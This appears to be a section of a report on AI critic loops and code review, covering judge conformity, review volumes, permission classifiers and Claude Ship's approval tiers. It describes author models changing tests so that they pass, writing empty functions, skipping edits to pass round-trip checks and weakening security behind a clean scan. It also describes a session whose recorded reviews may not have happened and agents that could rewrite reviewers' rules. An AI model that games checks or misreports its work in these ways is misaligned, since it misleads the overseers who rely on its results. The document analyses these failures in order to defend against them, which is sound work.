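In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged the same pieces of work separately, then read each other's verdicts and could change their own. Of 270 changed verdicts, 260 moved towards the majority. Such changes can be reasonable, because disagreement from most of the other models is a sign that a verdict may be wrong.

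In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the other models' opinions with random ones, and every judge changed its verdict at least as often as before. Random opinions disagree with a judge more often than real ones do, which may explain part of the result. But judges that follow random opinions are not responding to good arguments. With real opinions, Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1% of its verdicts, while GLM-5-Turbo changed only 0.7%. GLM-5-Turbo may have been better at resisting bad arguments, or it may have ignored good ones too.

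How often a model abandons a right answer depends on the model and on who disagrees with it. *SLMJury* (2026) tested debates in which three copies of a small model judged answers. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the copy that was right. Overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the copies usually agreed from the start.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of small open models on difficult mathematics and science questions. In the worst case, the copies changed 70% of their right answers to wrong ones after reading each other's reasoning. The final vote could also reject a right answer that some copies still gave. In the worst case, the group's accuracy was 32.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the right answer had been chosen whenever it was available.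 The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

Debate can also correct answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested eight combinations of models and benchmarks and found that changes from wrong to right were at least as common as changes from right to wrong in all eight. The difference was clearly larger than chance in only one. Models also changed many answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any other opinion. Qwen3-Plus did so 74% of the time on one benchmark and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 12% of the time. So some changes that look like a response to pressure from other models instead reflect a tendency to change answers when asked.

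Operators should be suspicious if the models come to agree after one exchange without a new test result, source or calculation. They can also test a critic by giving it a confident but false reply to an objection they know is correct. A critic that often withdraws correct objections in this test shouldn't read the author model's replies before giving its verdict.

Telling models to care about being right doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from abandoning right answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports an experiment in which models were promised a reward for correct answers and still abandoned them about as often as before.

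There is better evidence for keeping the models apart. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, copies that reviewed only their own answers did at least as well as the debaters, while the debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Song describes a small pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled the same work in turn. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. A loop with several critics should therefore save each critic's verdict before any of them reads another's. If a critic later changes its verdict, the program can require new evidence that someone can check.

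### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose the log function still returns the entire log when someone asks for 0 entries, and a test fails because of it. The author model can fix the function, or it can change the test to expect the entire log. Either way, the test passes and the loop stops.

Similarly, the agents that translated Bun wrote empty functions to satisfy the compiler. A model can even pass the round-trip test for documents by never editing anything, because it then returns a perfect copy of the original. Laban and colleagues therefore had to verify that the models were attempting the edits.

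In one version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues had the loop reject any revision that introduced a new warning from a security scanner. The scanner recorded no decline in security. But Claude Opus 4.5, which was not involved in accepting or rejecting revisions, found that hidden security problems had increased in 20.8% of sequences, compared with 12.5% without the scanner.

In one example, the author model deleted a function that validated users' input when asked to simplify the code. The scanner raised no warning because the database queries were still written safely. In another example, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and created a way around the permission checks.

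Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempts larger rewrites. Their figures don't support the claim about larger rewrites, because the model changed about 71,000 lines with the scanner and 72,000 without it. The increase may also be due to chance, since the difference between about 20 sequences in 96 and 12 in 96 isn't statistically significant. The result does show that code can pass every scan while becoming less secure, but it is weak evidence that the scanner made security worse.

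A loop can end up with flawed work that passes the scanner even if the author model doesn't exploit the scanner's weaknesses. For example, 10% of revisions might contain a flaw the scanner can detect, and another 10% a flaw it can't. If the loop rejects the first group, 10 of every 90 remaining revisions have a hidden flaw. The share with hidden flaws has risen from 10% to about 11%, but the operator sees no reported problems.

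An obvious sign of trouble is a revision that changes the tests along with the code, or reduces the number of tests that run. The change may be justified, for instance if a test was wrong, but a person should see it. Another sign is a score that keeps improving while a separate measure of the same quality doesn't.

For a separate measure, the operator needs at least one check that the author model never sees and that plays no part in the revisions. In SlopCodeBench, models saw only written requirements and none of the tests, so they weren't cheating. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of behaviour stated in the requirements in 66.8% of steps, but it passed all the tests of the new features, including the less obvious cases, in only 28.1%. A loop that stopped once the tests of the stated behaviour passed would have accepted many faulty programs.

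The author model should also be able to read the tests but not edit them. This prevents it from changing the tests so that its code passes, though it can still write code that handles only the tested cases. A hidden set of tests protects better against that, as long as the operator doesn't repeatedly feed the results back into the loop.

### Records of checks that may not have happened

The log entry "review complete, no faults found" may come from a thorough review, a call that crashed, or a review that a model claims to have done but didn't. If the program saves only that final line, nobody can later tell which one happened.

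Song ran into this problem while auditing the 900 review sessions in the experiment on choosing a critic. For the 540 reviews by outside models, the files recorded which model Song had requested, when the call happened and how long it took, and Song could compare the reviews with the models' raw output. The 360 reviews by Claude had no raw output. A Claude session had run them and then written the results into files, and in several runs all 30 files had the same timestamp.

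In the self-review run that Song excluded, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The session could have copied real findings into the script to save them, or it could have invented or edited them, and the files would look the same either way. Song fairly describes the other Claude records as unverified, though the reviews may well be genuine.

Song removed 14 failed calls, which were outside reviews that had crashed, timed out or returned something the software couldn't read. The original analysis had counted them as reviews that found no errors. If a loop that stops when the critic reports no errors counted them the same way, it would accept the work after each failure. The failures made up 2.6% of the outside reviews, and included 8 of the 90 that Gemini 2.5 Flash did without seeing the original request.

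The failed calls also affected the conclusions. Gemini Flash's F1 was 3.0 points higher without the request than with it when Song excluded the failed calls, but only 0.9 points higher when Song counted them as empty reviews.

Signs of an unreliable record include missing raw output, identical timestamps, reviews that finish implausibly fast, and a critic that suddenly stops finding errors. An operator can occasionally plant a known error to check that the critic is still working.

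The program that calls the critic should record each call itself rather than ask a model to report what it did. It should save the raw output, the model's name, the start and end times and the exact version of the work that the critic read. It should label failed calls separately and never count them as approval. Song's audit is decent evidence for these measures, because it could check only the reviews that had such records. Even those records showed only which model Song had requested, and couldn't prove which version the developer's servers had run.

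### Signs and remedies

| Problem | Sign | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage over handovers | Numbers or names change outside the passage under discussion | Use short documents, leave out irrelevant files, and compare versions with software | Laban and colleagues measured clear gains from shorter documents and fewer files, but didn't test the comparison in a loop |
| Declining security | Complexity rises, or a small request leads to a large rewrite | List the protections and reject revisions that remove one | One experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a model judged the results |
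| Agreement on a wrong answer | Verdicts converge without new evidence | Save separate verdicts first, and require evidence for a change | Small models did as well or better without seeing each other's answers, according to Bertalanič and Fortuna |
| Work that only passes the check | Tests change along with the code, or a hidden measure fails to improve | Stop the author model from editing tests, and keep one check hidden | Indirect: hidden tests found many more faults in Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark |
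| Unverifiable records | Raw output is missing, timestamps are identical, or failed calls count as clean reviews | Have the calling program save the raw output and label failures | Song could check the records that had these details, but not the others |

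## Model reviewers compared with human reviewers

Several remedies for a loop's errors end with a person looking at the work, and people can look at only so much. According to @IT, the number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 changes, reading them all would take

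$$30{,}000 \times \frac{10}{60} = 5{,}000 \text{ hours a day}$$

At an assumed ten minutes per change, reviewing the changes would take 625 people, each reading for eight hours without a break. In May, 52 people could have done it. At two minutes per change, Anthropic would still need 125 people who did nothing else.

Models can handle a large volume of reviews, but they aren't always cheap. Anthropic's customers pay $15 to $25 for an average review, so 30,000 reviews a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000. A ten-minute review by an engineer who earns $90 to $150 an hour also costs $15 to $25. Cloudflare's average of $1.19 per review is equivalent to a wage of about $7 an hour. The price advantage depends on which model reviewer a team uses and how thorough it is. Models can handle more volume in either case, because no company could hire and train hundreds of reviewers in four months.

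### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

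AI reviewers filled most of the gap. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. People wrote comments on only 21%, down from 39%. Because the number of pull requests grew so much, the table converts these percentages to approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
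|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but there were also more reviewers, and the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. Approvals without comments nearly tripled, and changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding no fault, but that probably doesn't explain most of these approvals, because each reviewer's approvals without comments doubled while their reviews with comments stayed flat.

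He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they stress that their two measures miss many defects. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change than to open a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much that would have led to a revert. The company cut human review and added AI review during the same months, so its records can't distinguish between these explanations.

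Other companies report similar pressure. At Assembled, a software company, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents, its chief technology officer, John Wang, reports in *Code review bottlenecks* (2026). Engineers wrote more code but merged only slightly more of it. At Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the volume, so the rate per change held roughly steady but customers experienced more incidents.

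The Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team also uses tests, staged releases and human approval of riskier changes, so the lower share of reverts can't be credited to model reviewers alone.

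Trellis (2026) reports that review did not become a bottleneck and that the burden of review per unit of code fell. Its developers' output rose by 55% and review comments by only 19%, while the number of changes that reviewers requested per pull request stayed flat. The burden did fall, but comments per unit of output also fell by nearly a quarter, which He and colleagues would count as a sign of thinner review. The figures are equally consistent with better code and with less attentive reviewers.

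### A head-to-head test on commands

A direct comparison would give people and models the same work, with known faults, and count how many each missed. Anthropic has run a test like this, but on commands rather than code changes.

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user for permission before it ran a command that could do damage, such as deleting files. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides whether to allow the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.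 The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both blocked and how many neither blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
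| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the testers could have stopped a command, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, well below their already low average, so those commands were also harder for people to catch.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The article also doesn't give the classifier's false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. One customer, Gusto, found a block in about 10% of its sessions, which suggests that the classifier isn't extremely strict, but outsiders can't tell how many of those blocks were mistakes.

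The testers risked nothing, and people may be more careful with their own files. But users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, which gives little reason to expect more care. Most of those prompts are presumably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In the experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

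Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

These results don't transfer easily to other kinds of review. A command that deletes a production database is obviously dangerous, and a reviewer can judge it from little more than the command and the user's request. An engineer judging the design of a payment system has to know what the company promised its customers and which other programs depend on the code. A biologist judging a hypothesis has to know what a good experiment would look like. Human researchers who reviewed the two AI-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues'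 study rejected both outright, although the loop's own critic had found many of the same faults and treated them as less serious.

People also treat permission prompts differently from plans. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. Some of the rejected plans were probably fine and the user just wanted something else, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch bad plans. But users who reject two plans in five are clearly reading them. The 13.6% figure is therefore much better evidence of how people click through prompts than of how well an engineer reads a design.

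### Who reviews the changes that agents write

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review and 7,625 had reviews only from AI, so 84% had no recorded human review.

The counts in the paper's table support the 84% figure. The paper's text incorrectly gives the share of reviewed pull requests in which both people and AI took part as 40.34%. The correct share is 31.09% (4,034 of 12,975), as in the table. With the 40.34% figure, the shares for the three types of review would add up to 109%.

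The 84% mostly doesn't reflect neglect of AI-written code in particular. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 69.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded human part, compared with 69.2% of those that people wrote. In the remaining repositories, the share for agents works out to about 90%, so the type of project seems to matter a great deal.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report a more reassuring trend. In their sample, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that share fell towards 14% by early 2026. The share for human-written pull requests was steady at about 14%. A third study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers repositories from 224 organisations and AI developers. People formally reviewed about 80%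 of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of it.

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions.

| Study | Pull requests counted | What counts as human review | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Written by agents, merged or not | A recorded comment by any person | 84% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Written by agents and merged | Review by any person, apparently including whoever ran the agent | Over 50%, falling towards 14% |
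| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Showing traces of AI use | A formal review by someone other than the author | About 28% |

If an engineer asks an agent for a change, reads the result, approves it without a comment and merges it, Duma and colleagues would count the change as unreviewed, because they can't distinguish a silent approval from no review. Agarwal and colleagues could count it as reviewed. They note that the developer who ran the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

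Agarwal and colleagues also leave out pull requests that nobody merged, and many of those may never have had a reader. The period matters too, because Duma and colleagues used data from 2025, when the unreviewed share in Agarwal and colleagues' sample was still high.

The 8-point gap in *Comprehension Audits* disappears when each contributor counts equally, rather than each pull request, so a few very productive people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", a group with unusually heavy automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so they already worked with less review than their colleagues.

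### Why merge rates don't measure correctness

Some studies compare AI and human reviewers by what happened to the pull requests they reviewed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous et al., 2026) examines agent-written pull requests that had comments but no formal approval or rejection. Developers merged 127 of the 281 (45.2%) that only AI tools had commented on, and 804 of the 1,176 (68.4%) that only people had commented on. Excluding pull requests that were still open narrows the gap slightly, to 56% against 76%.

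The paper's data doesn't establish its conclusion that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people, because people choose what to comment on, while AI tools usually comment on whatever arrives. A project's developers are more likely to read a change they want. If nobody wants it, the only comments may come from software, and the change then goes unmerged for reasons unrelated to those comments.

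Not all of the AI tools were language models. GitHub's security scanner, which mainly applies fixed rules to code, reviewed 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that developers closed without merging.

The paper attributes the closures to noisy comments. It counted comments as useful if they contained words connected with matters such as crashes, security or performance. In 60% of the closed pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments qualified. A correct remark that the log function returns every entry when `n` is 0 could therefore count as noise. More importantly, the paper didn't calculate the same figure for the AI-only pull requests that developers merged, so their comments may have been just as noisy.

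Even a perfect comparison of merge rates wouldn't show which critic is better, because a critic can raise its merge rate by praising faulty changes. Suppose four of ten proposed changes have a serious fault that can't be repaired. A critic that identifies all four leads to six merges, while a critic that praises everything leads to ten.

Whether a pull request is merged depends heavily on who can merge it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that among merged pull requests, the submitting account did the merging for 77.5% of agent-written ones and 57.6% of human-written ones. Characteristics of the submitter explained far more of the merge outcomes than reviews and discussion did. Each additional reviewer comment was associated with slightly higher odds of a merge for human-written changes and slightly lower odds for agent-written ones.

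Revert rates are a closer measure of correctness, but they can make model review look better than it is. According to Zartis, a consultancy, Meta reports that changes its system merged automatically were reverted a third as often as other changes. But the system had picked those changes because they looked unlikely to cause trouble. A fair test would randomly assign changes of similar risk to human or model review and count the errors that users later ran into.

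### People and models together

OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4-generation model it had trained to criticise code, both alone and working with human reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reported that on code with naturally occurring errors, judges preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the human reviewers did, but it reported some that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

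*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Compared with the better of the two, teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also lost on decisions and did better on creative work. Finding faults mostly involves making decisions, and models are getting better at it, so these results are discouraging for plans to have a person oversee a strong AI critic. But the experiments predate mid-2023, and few of them resemble the review of a large code change.

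A person and a model together can easily do worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose the model finds 80 of 100 errors and the person finds 50, including 40 that the model also found. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 90. But if the person only reads the model's list and wrongly dismisses a quarter of the real errors on it, 60 remain, 20 fewer than the model found alone. The person also removes some false alarms, which may be useful.

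Anthropic's experiment with commands is a newer and more extreme case. When either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, the testers added only 6 stops to the classifier's 937. If the testers had been able to overrule the classifier, and had approved the same commands they approved on their own, the combined system would have stopped only 137.

Dividing the work between people and models may be more promising than having both judge the same thing. Wang reports that Assembled built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk pull requests, and the number merged rose to 2.4 times the level before coding agents. For large pull requests, it rose to 3.5 times, although the automated reviewer generally didn't approve those. A plausible reason is that engineers who no longer had to read small changes had time for the large ones. Wang measured speed rather than errors.

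### What people add when they read

Some requirements aren't written down. A company may have promised one customer never to show log entries from before a certain date. If the code breaks that promise, neither the tests nor an AI critic can find the fault, but an engineer who knows about the promise can. Once the team writes the rule down, the next critic can check it. According to @IT, Anthropic's code owners do this by keeping a file for the AI reviewers that lists what matters in their part of the code. A loop can therefore take over checking such requirements one at a time, but someone has to notice each of them first.

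People can also take responsibility. A model can write a fix, but it can't answer to a customer or a court. Under the Claude Code team's rule, "You land it, you own it", whoever merges a small or medium-sized change usually fixes it if something goes wrong. Anthropic now sells a tool that lets Claude approve routine changes by itself, but the company warns that it "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", so the buyer carries the risk. The survey that Kerner reported asked engineers and engineering leaders whom they would hold accountable if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. The person who requested the change was named by 48%, and the person who approved it by only 14%.

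Engineers also used to learn how their software works by reviewing each other's changes, as Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review*. The Claude Code team accepts the loss of this knowledge. None of its members knows the whole program, and when someone needs to understand a part of it, they ask Claude, which can explain the current code within minutes. This seems a reasonable way to look up a detail. It helps less when an engineer doesn't know there is a question to ask, and a team that no longer knows the code could miss a wrong explanation.

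All of this depends on people reading the changes, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same repositories fell over the same period.

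A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found a smaller rise in approval, from 30.5% to 36.6%, between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. About half the reviewers approved more often, and 28% approved less often. Four simple measures of how they worded their comments showed no decline. Growing approval may be partly justified, since reviewers learn what an agent does well. Neither study had data on which pull requests contained errors, so the results don't show whether the rise reflects earned trust or carelessness.

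The rising approval and the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found could both have occurred if more pull requests had a human reviewer but each reviewer looked less closely.

In the survey in Kerner's article, conducted by the engineering publication LeadDev, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. But 82% also said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Both can be true, because the agent may review first and a person afterwards. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review as a separate product and benefits if readers worry about both overworked people and agents that check their own work.

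People who reviewed code manually often did not fully understand it. Of the respondents, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system, which is the knowledge human reviewers are supposed to contribute.

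Someone choosing between a human reviewer and a model needs to know how many errors each misses. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said their organisations track no measure of code review.

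## Deciding which changes a person must check

If a team produces 1,000 changes a day and its people can read 100, someone has to choose the 100. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes are faulty and the loop catches 30 of them, so 20 faults get past it. People catch half of the remaining faults in the changes they read. If they pick 100 changes at random, they will see about 2 of the 20 faults and stop 1. If they read the riskiest tenth instead, and it holds half the remaining faults, they will see 10 and stop 5:

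$$20 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1 \qquad\qquad 20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5$$

Reading the riskiest changes has a greater advantage over random reading when faults in those changes also cost more. If a fault costs $10,000 on average in the riskiest tenth and $200 elsewhere, the 20 faults would cost $102,000 a day. Random reading would save about $5,100 a day, and reading the riskiest tenth would save $50,000.

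Reading faster to cover more changes can let more faults through. If the riskiest fifth holds 13 of the 20 faults, and people skim those 200 changes in the same hours and catch only a quarter of the faults they see, they stop about 3. The assumption that people catch half the faults they see may also be optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only one in twenty of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. At that rate, reading the riskiest tenth would stop one fault every two days.

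### What makes a change worth reading

Let *q* be the chance that a change still contains a fault after the loop has finished, *h* the chance that a reader catches it, and *c* what the fault would cost. Reading the change is worthwhile if

$$q \times h \times c > \text{cost of the reader's time}$$

With *q* at 2% and *h* at 50%, reading a change saves, on average, 1% of the cost of a fault. A clumsy sentence on a help page might cost $100, so reading the change saves $1 but takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, which costs about $20. If a fault in a payment system might cost $100,000, the same ten minutes saves $1,000.

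Teams rarely know these numbers, but they can ask how much harm an error would do, whether they could undo it, and whether an external check exists. The first two answers determine *c*, and a good external check lowers *q*.

| Cost of an error | Undoing it | External check | Example | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Strong or weak | Wording on an internal help page | None, apart from audits |
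| High | Easy | Strong | A faster search function, with tests that compare it with the old one | One person looks at the tests |
| High | Easy | Weak | New instructions for a customer-service model | One person reads the change, and a few customers get it first |
| High | Hard | Strong | A script that moves customer records to a new database, after a rehearsal on a copy | One person examines the rehearsal before the real run |
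| High | Hard | Weak | A new rule about who can read customers' logs | Two people read the change |

The same table applies to analyses and hypotheses. An analyst's rough chart for a team meeting belongs in the first row. A bad proposal to test a drug on cells can waste a few weeks of laboratory work, so an expert can choose quickly from a list of proposals. A proposal to give the drug to patients belongs in the last row.

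Restoring the old code doesn't always undo the damage. If the log page shows one customer's entries to another, engineers can restore the previous version in a minute, but the second customer has already seen the entries. Damage can also grow before anyone notices the error. A wrong tax rate is easy to correct on the first day, but after three months the company may have sent thousands of wrong invoices.

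An engineer can often move a change to a lower-risk category by adding a feature flag, which lets someone turn a new feature off without a new release, or a backup, which makes a deletion reversible. An hour spent on either may prevent more damage than an hour spent reading the change.

一色, in *AIが書いたコードは「ブラックボックス」でいい？*, reports similar advice from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny sees no need to read a prototype's code if its failure would do little harm. He wants production code that Claude writes to meet a higher standard than code that people write.

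### How the Claude Code team sorts its changes

The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. The aim is to save human review time without causing more reverts or incidents. According to Wang, the team counts the time people spend both reviewing code and repairing bad code, because shorter reviews save no time overall if repairs take that much longer. It tracks the number of human approvals and comments on each pull request, and how long the pull request waits for a person.

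Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session. Once the pull request is open, automated checks test the change on every platform, a group of agents looks for bugs, and a separate review covers security problems. A failed check or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.

A classifier then reads the change and decides how many people must approve it. @IT gives the tiers with examples:

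| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive parts such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can call in another person even when the tier doesn't require one. This is sensible because no person would otherwise review a change that the first classifier wrongly rates as low risk. A harmful change can look routine, as did a line that would have broken a login system at Anthropic.

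Changes to some file paths should always go to a person. Similarly, according to Osmani, the `/ship` command won't commit files whose names suggest passwords or other secrets, or files that set rules for Claude, so the developer has to commit those by hand. The rule files are easy to overlook, but an agent that could rewrite the reviewers' instructions could weaken every later review, even if the edit looked harmless.

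An approved change enters a merge queue, which repeats all the checks on the latest version of the program with the change applied. This catches pairs of changes that work separately but fail together, such as when one renames a function and the other calls it by the old name. New behaviour usually goes to Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag, and then to the public in two stages. The change's author and an engineer on duty that week watch for trouble, and they can switch off a flag quickly or revert a broken build.

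These layers are not fully independent, because Claude writes the code and also does much of the reviewing. A fault it can't recognise may pass several of them. The tests, the human approvals and the rollback don't share that weakness, though rollback helps only after someone has noticed the fault.

The team still lacks a circuit breaker, a rule that would automatically require more human approval when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval. This order seems right, because a team that relies on rollback needs to react quickly when faults start to increase.

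### Twice the merges and a smaller share of reverts

The team's revert rate fell by more than 40% from June to September 2026, while merges more than doubled. The drop can't all be attributed to AI review, for several reasons, including the team's other layers of checks.

A different mix of changes could produce the same result. In this invented example, the team makes as many ordinary changes as before but three times as many small ones:

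| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | 500, with 20 reverts | 500, with 20 reverts |
| Small changes | 500, with 2 reverts | 1,500, with 6 reverts |
| All changes | 1,000, with 22 reverts | 2,000, with 26 reverts |
| Share of reverts | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Merges doubled and the share that were reverted fell by 41%, although neither small nor large changes became safer. Agents make small changes easy to produce, so a shift toward them is quite plausible.

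The author model also improved. *Claude Code's Next Era* (Latent.Space, 2026) lists Anthropic's releases over the period, including Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. In a conversation Willison published, one speaker called Fable a step change and said it could produce many features in a single attempt. Better first drafts would lower the share of reverts even if the reviewers had not improved.

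Engineers can also deal with a fault by switching off a feature flag or writing a correction instead of reverting the change, so more use of flags could lower the revert rate without reducing the number of faults. Changes merged in late September had only a couple of weeks to cause problems before the team published its figures in mid-October.

Some faults never lead to a revert. *The Snake That Ate Itself*, Tech Trenches' hostile review of Claude Code's source, which leaked in March 2026, describes a function of 3,167 lines and a known bug that wasted 250,000 calls a day to Anthropic's servers. The team had shipped the bug even though a comment in the code documented it. The leak came before the June-to-September period, so it isn't evidence about the present code, but code with both faults could still have a low revert rate.

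The figures are also Anthropic's own, and nobody has checked them independently, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out. To isolate the effect of AI review, the team would have to switch it off for a random selection of changes over the same months and compare the faults users ran into with and without it.

### Claude Ship

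In October, Anthropic's public review product still left approval to people, although Anthropic already let some low-risk changes to its own repositories merge after automated checks alone. In November, it began selling that option to customers as part of Claude Ship. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes three agents. Code Review looks for faults. PR Steward handles failed checks, conflicts and comments, and after each update explains what it changed and how to undo it, but it can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals decides whether a change may go ahead without a person.

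The team writes the approval policy in ordinary language and stores it in a file with the code. A policy might allow Claude to approve corrections to documentation, require one person for billing code and require two for any change to the policy itself. The policy can rely on Code Review's findings or on the team's own classifiers, which can be questions such as "Does this change affect what customers pay?" If the team also switches on GitHub's automatic merging, a pull request can be merged without any action by a person.

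In the policy, a team can choose whether the author of a change counts as one of its required approvers (Spargo, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*). If the author counts, the only human approval may come from the person who asked the agent for the change.

Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs, and sensibly recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which Claude reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. Suppose people review 600 changes in a month as usual, and Claude would have approved 400 of them. If the reviewers found a serious fault in 6 of those 400, Claude would have let through at least 6 faulty changes, or 1.5% of the changes it approved. The team can read those six and might find that four involved billing code that the policy described too vaguely.

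The true number could be higher, because the human reviewers will have missed some faults too. A month in observe-only mode gives a useful comparison only if people review at least some of the changes properly, rather than approving most of the 400 without reading them. The mode can also cost money, because a policy that relies on Code Review still triggers a paid review.

In Anthropic's example of a change that Claude approved, a mistake would have done little harm and been easy to undo. A customer had misunderstood a page of documentation, and a product manager asked Claude whether a fix was under way. Claude opened a pull request with a correction, Code Review found nothing that should block it, a documentation reviewer approved it, and the change merged that evening.

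Customers may not get the same results as Anthropic. The company, quoted by ITPro, describes Claude's review there as "one layer of a broader process". Switching on Claude Ship doesn't give a customer feature flags, thousands of tests or employees who try each new version first. Without those, more of the customer's changes belong in the rows of the table that need a person.

### Measuring what the loop misses

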